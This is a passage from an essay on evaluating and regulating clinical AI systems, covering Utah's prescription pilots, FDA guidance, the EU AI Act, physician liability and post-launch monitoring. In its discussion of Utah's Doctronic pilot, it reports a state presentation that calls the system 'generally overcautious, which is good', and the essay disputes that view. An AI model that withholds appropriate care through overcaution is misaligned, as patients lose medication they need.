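Agreement with physicians is a sensible target here because the benefits Nolla advertises are lower cost and quicker access. It would be the wrong test for a policy meant to outperform physicians. A system that disagreed with them in 10% of cases would miss a 95% agreement target even if it was right in nine out of ten of those cases, and a system that copied all their mistakes would meet it. In the diuretic study by Lee and colleagues, clinicians disagreed with each other on 22.9% of decisions. A 95% target would have ruled out both the learned policy and the average clinician.

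Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions, measures agreement more carefully. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. This standard is fairer where practice varies, though it still equates agreement with success. The presentation also describes the system as generally overcautious, "which is good", but caution does harm if it leaves someone without a blood pressure drug they should be taking.

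The pilots also loosen review before anyone knows whether patients benefit. After about three months of Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. In Doctronic's own analyses of cases where its system and clinicians disagreed, the risk was minor to moderate at most. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were due in later phases. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Checking safety first is reasonable when renewing prescriptions that a doctor has already judged worthwhile. There is no such prior judgment for a sepsis policy, whose benefit is still in doubt.

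Utah's medical licensing board objected that nobody had consulted it about the Doctronic pilot and that the pilot put residents at risk. HealthDay reports that the state kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list, and that Nolla met the board before being approved. A physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, so at least the company does not choose everyone who checks its work.

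### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US law exempts from device regulation some software whose basis clinicians can independently review. The FDA issued its current guidance on this exemption on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law's four conditions, and a learned policy for septic shock would have difficulty meeting most of them.

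Software loses the exemption if it analyses a medical image or a pattern of repeated measurements from a monitoring device. Occasional vital signs generally do not count as a pattern, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor do. A sepsis system that took blood pressure directly from the bedside monitor would therefore probably count as a medical device, even if its recommendations came with a clear explanation.

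The software must also inform clinicians' judgement without replacing or directing it. In the FDA's view, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a specific treatment output or directive fails this condition. However, the agency does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That concession is unlikely to cover the opening case, in which guidelines support either approach to further fluid. A system that chose between two accepted treatments probably could not use it unless it offered both, although its advice might be worth more there than in cases where every competent doctor would do the same thing.

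In one of the FDA's examples, software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation for a radiology report remains regulated as a device if its information cannot be traced to "well-understood and accepted sources". A pattern that a program has found in old hospital records may not meet that standard if no guideline or textbook mentions it.

To meet the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that makers provide the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. With this information, the doctor in the opening case could see that the system had no information about the patient's lungs, or that nobody had tested it in a trial. A doctor with only minutes to act cannot review much, and National Law Review points out that the agency will also consider how urgent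 the decision is and how far the software automates it.

A system can still depart from usual practice, but it is then regulated as a device, and the FDA can ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. This is reasonable, because a doctor cannot get that evidence by reading a description of the algorithm.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Makers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These duties do not yet bind the makers of such devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

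Article 14 does not require a system to agree with anyone. But it addresses only one of the two errors in the calculation at the start of this section, relying too much on a system, and has no provision about rejecting good advice. A hospital could comply with it even if its reviewers stopped half of all good departures.

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Doctors in the United States are generally liable for harm caused by care that falls below the accepted standard. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this rule to AI advice. If an AI system recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, a doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient may be liable, because the dose was not standard care. Giving the usual dose instead is unlikely to make the doctor liable, even if the higher dose would have saved the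 patient. Price and colleagues concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they had already decided, which removes most of its potential benefit.

Jurors may be more open to AI advice than this. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in invented cases where a patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not give doctors similar protection. Online judgements of short scenarios, without lawyers or expert witnesses, are only a rough guide to a trial, but these suggest that doctors may overestimate the legal safety of ignoring a system.

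Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company behind a prescribing system would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. She said this was "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Utah's agreements suspend enforcement of certain state rules, but according to Holland & Knight they neither shield companies and clinicians from liability nor change the standard of care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent bad prescriptions, but it also gives the company less reason to recommend anything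 a physician would find unusual.

Fear of liability could make review less useful by leading reviewers to stop more good departures. In the earlier calculation for the system with 80 good and 20 bad departures, if reviewers stopped 50% of good departures instead of 29% and still caught the same share of bad ones, the total would fall from about 47 to 30. The share of bad departures needed to justify review would rise from 10% to 17%.

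Liability should discourage doctors less in the opening case, because more fluid and more norepinephrine are both accepted practice there, so a doctor who followed the recommendation on the screen would not be leaving standard care. Liability discourages departures most when no guideline supports them, and those departures usually have the least evidence behind them. A successful trial could provide that evidence and reduce the liability, since guidelines would probably adopt the result and make the departure standard care.

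The rules generally favour systems that agree with clinicians. Utah's pilot requires agreement before it can progress, the US exemption is easiest to obtain for advice with familiar sources, and liability makes a doctor's usual plan safer to defend. This bias does little harm when policies are untested, and probably prevents some. It becomes a problem once trial evidence supports a policy's departures from what clinicians do. Regulators could then judge systems by their agreement with clinicians where the right treatment is well established, and by patients' outcomes where the system is supposed to improve on current practice.

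### Monitoring after launch

Approval rests on how a system performed with the patients, staff and equipment of an earlier period. Zhao advises continuing to track the system's treatment recommendations, overrides, data quality, and patients' outcomes overall and in subgroups. A substantial change should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version or a new prospective study.

Overrides are most useful when clinicians record a reason. If clinicians cite fluid in the lungs in 30 out of 100 overrides, developers learn that the system lacks an important input. Comparing mortality between patients whose doctors followed the advice and those whose doctors overrode it would be misleading because of confounding by indication, since doctors override for reasons related to how the patient is doing.

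*Drift* is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, tests or standards of care change. Tracking deaths is a slow way to detect it. In a hospital that treats 300 patients with septic shock a year, a rise in mortality from 15% to 18% would have only about a one-in-three chance of standing out from ordinary variation within a year. Changes in the policy's inputs and recommendations show up sooner. If the laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, the recommended doses may shift the same day. Utah state officials asked the medical board to help evaluate several long-term approaches to regulation, including the assessment of drift.

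*Loss of skill* would weaken clinicians' review. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to find polyps. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and finding polyps is a visual task, unlike choosing a dose. But if relying on a system's advice had a similar effect on reviewers, they would catch fewer of its bad departures from usual practice. Clinicians' own treatment plans would also get worse, so the system could appear to overtake them without having improved.

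*Records shaped by the system's advice* make later learning harder. If a hospital with 10,000 similar decisions a year accepted advice as often as physicians did in the insulin trial, only about 100 patients would receive anything else, and those would be unusual patients whose doctors had a reason to object. The records would contain almost no evidence about any alternative, including the treatment doctors used to prefer. A new policy trained on them would mostly learn to copy the old one, including its mistakes, and people could mistake the agreement between the two for confirmation. Zhao asks developers to report whether recommendations alter documentation or future training data. At a minimum, the hospital needs to store each recommendation, whether the clinician saw it, the clinician's earlier plan and the treatment given.

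A hospital could address all four problems by withholding the system's advice for a randomly chosen 10% of patients. Their doctors would continue to practise unaided, their records would preserve some variety in treatment, and their outcomes would provide a fair comparison for the joint policy. With 5,000 patients a year and a mortality of 15%, the margin of error on the difference in mortality between the groups would be about 3.3 percentage points after one year and 1.5 after five. Doctors who had picked up habits from the system would also apply them to these patients, which would make the system's effect look smaller than it is.

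Patients in the silent group would also lose whatever benefit the system provides. This is easy to justify until a trial shows that the system helps. After that, the hospital could limit randomisation to decisions where two treatments have nearly equal estimated results, so that no patient loses much.
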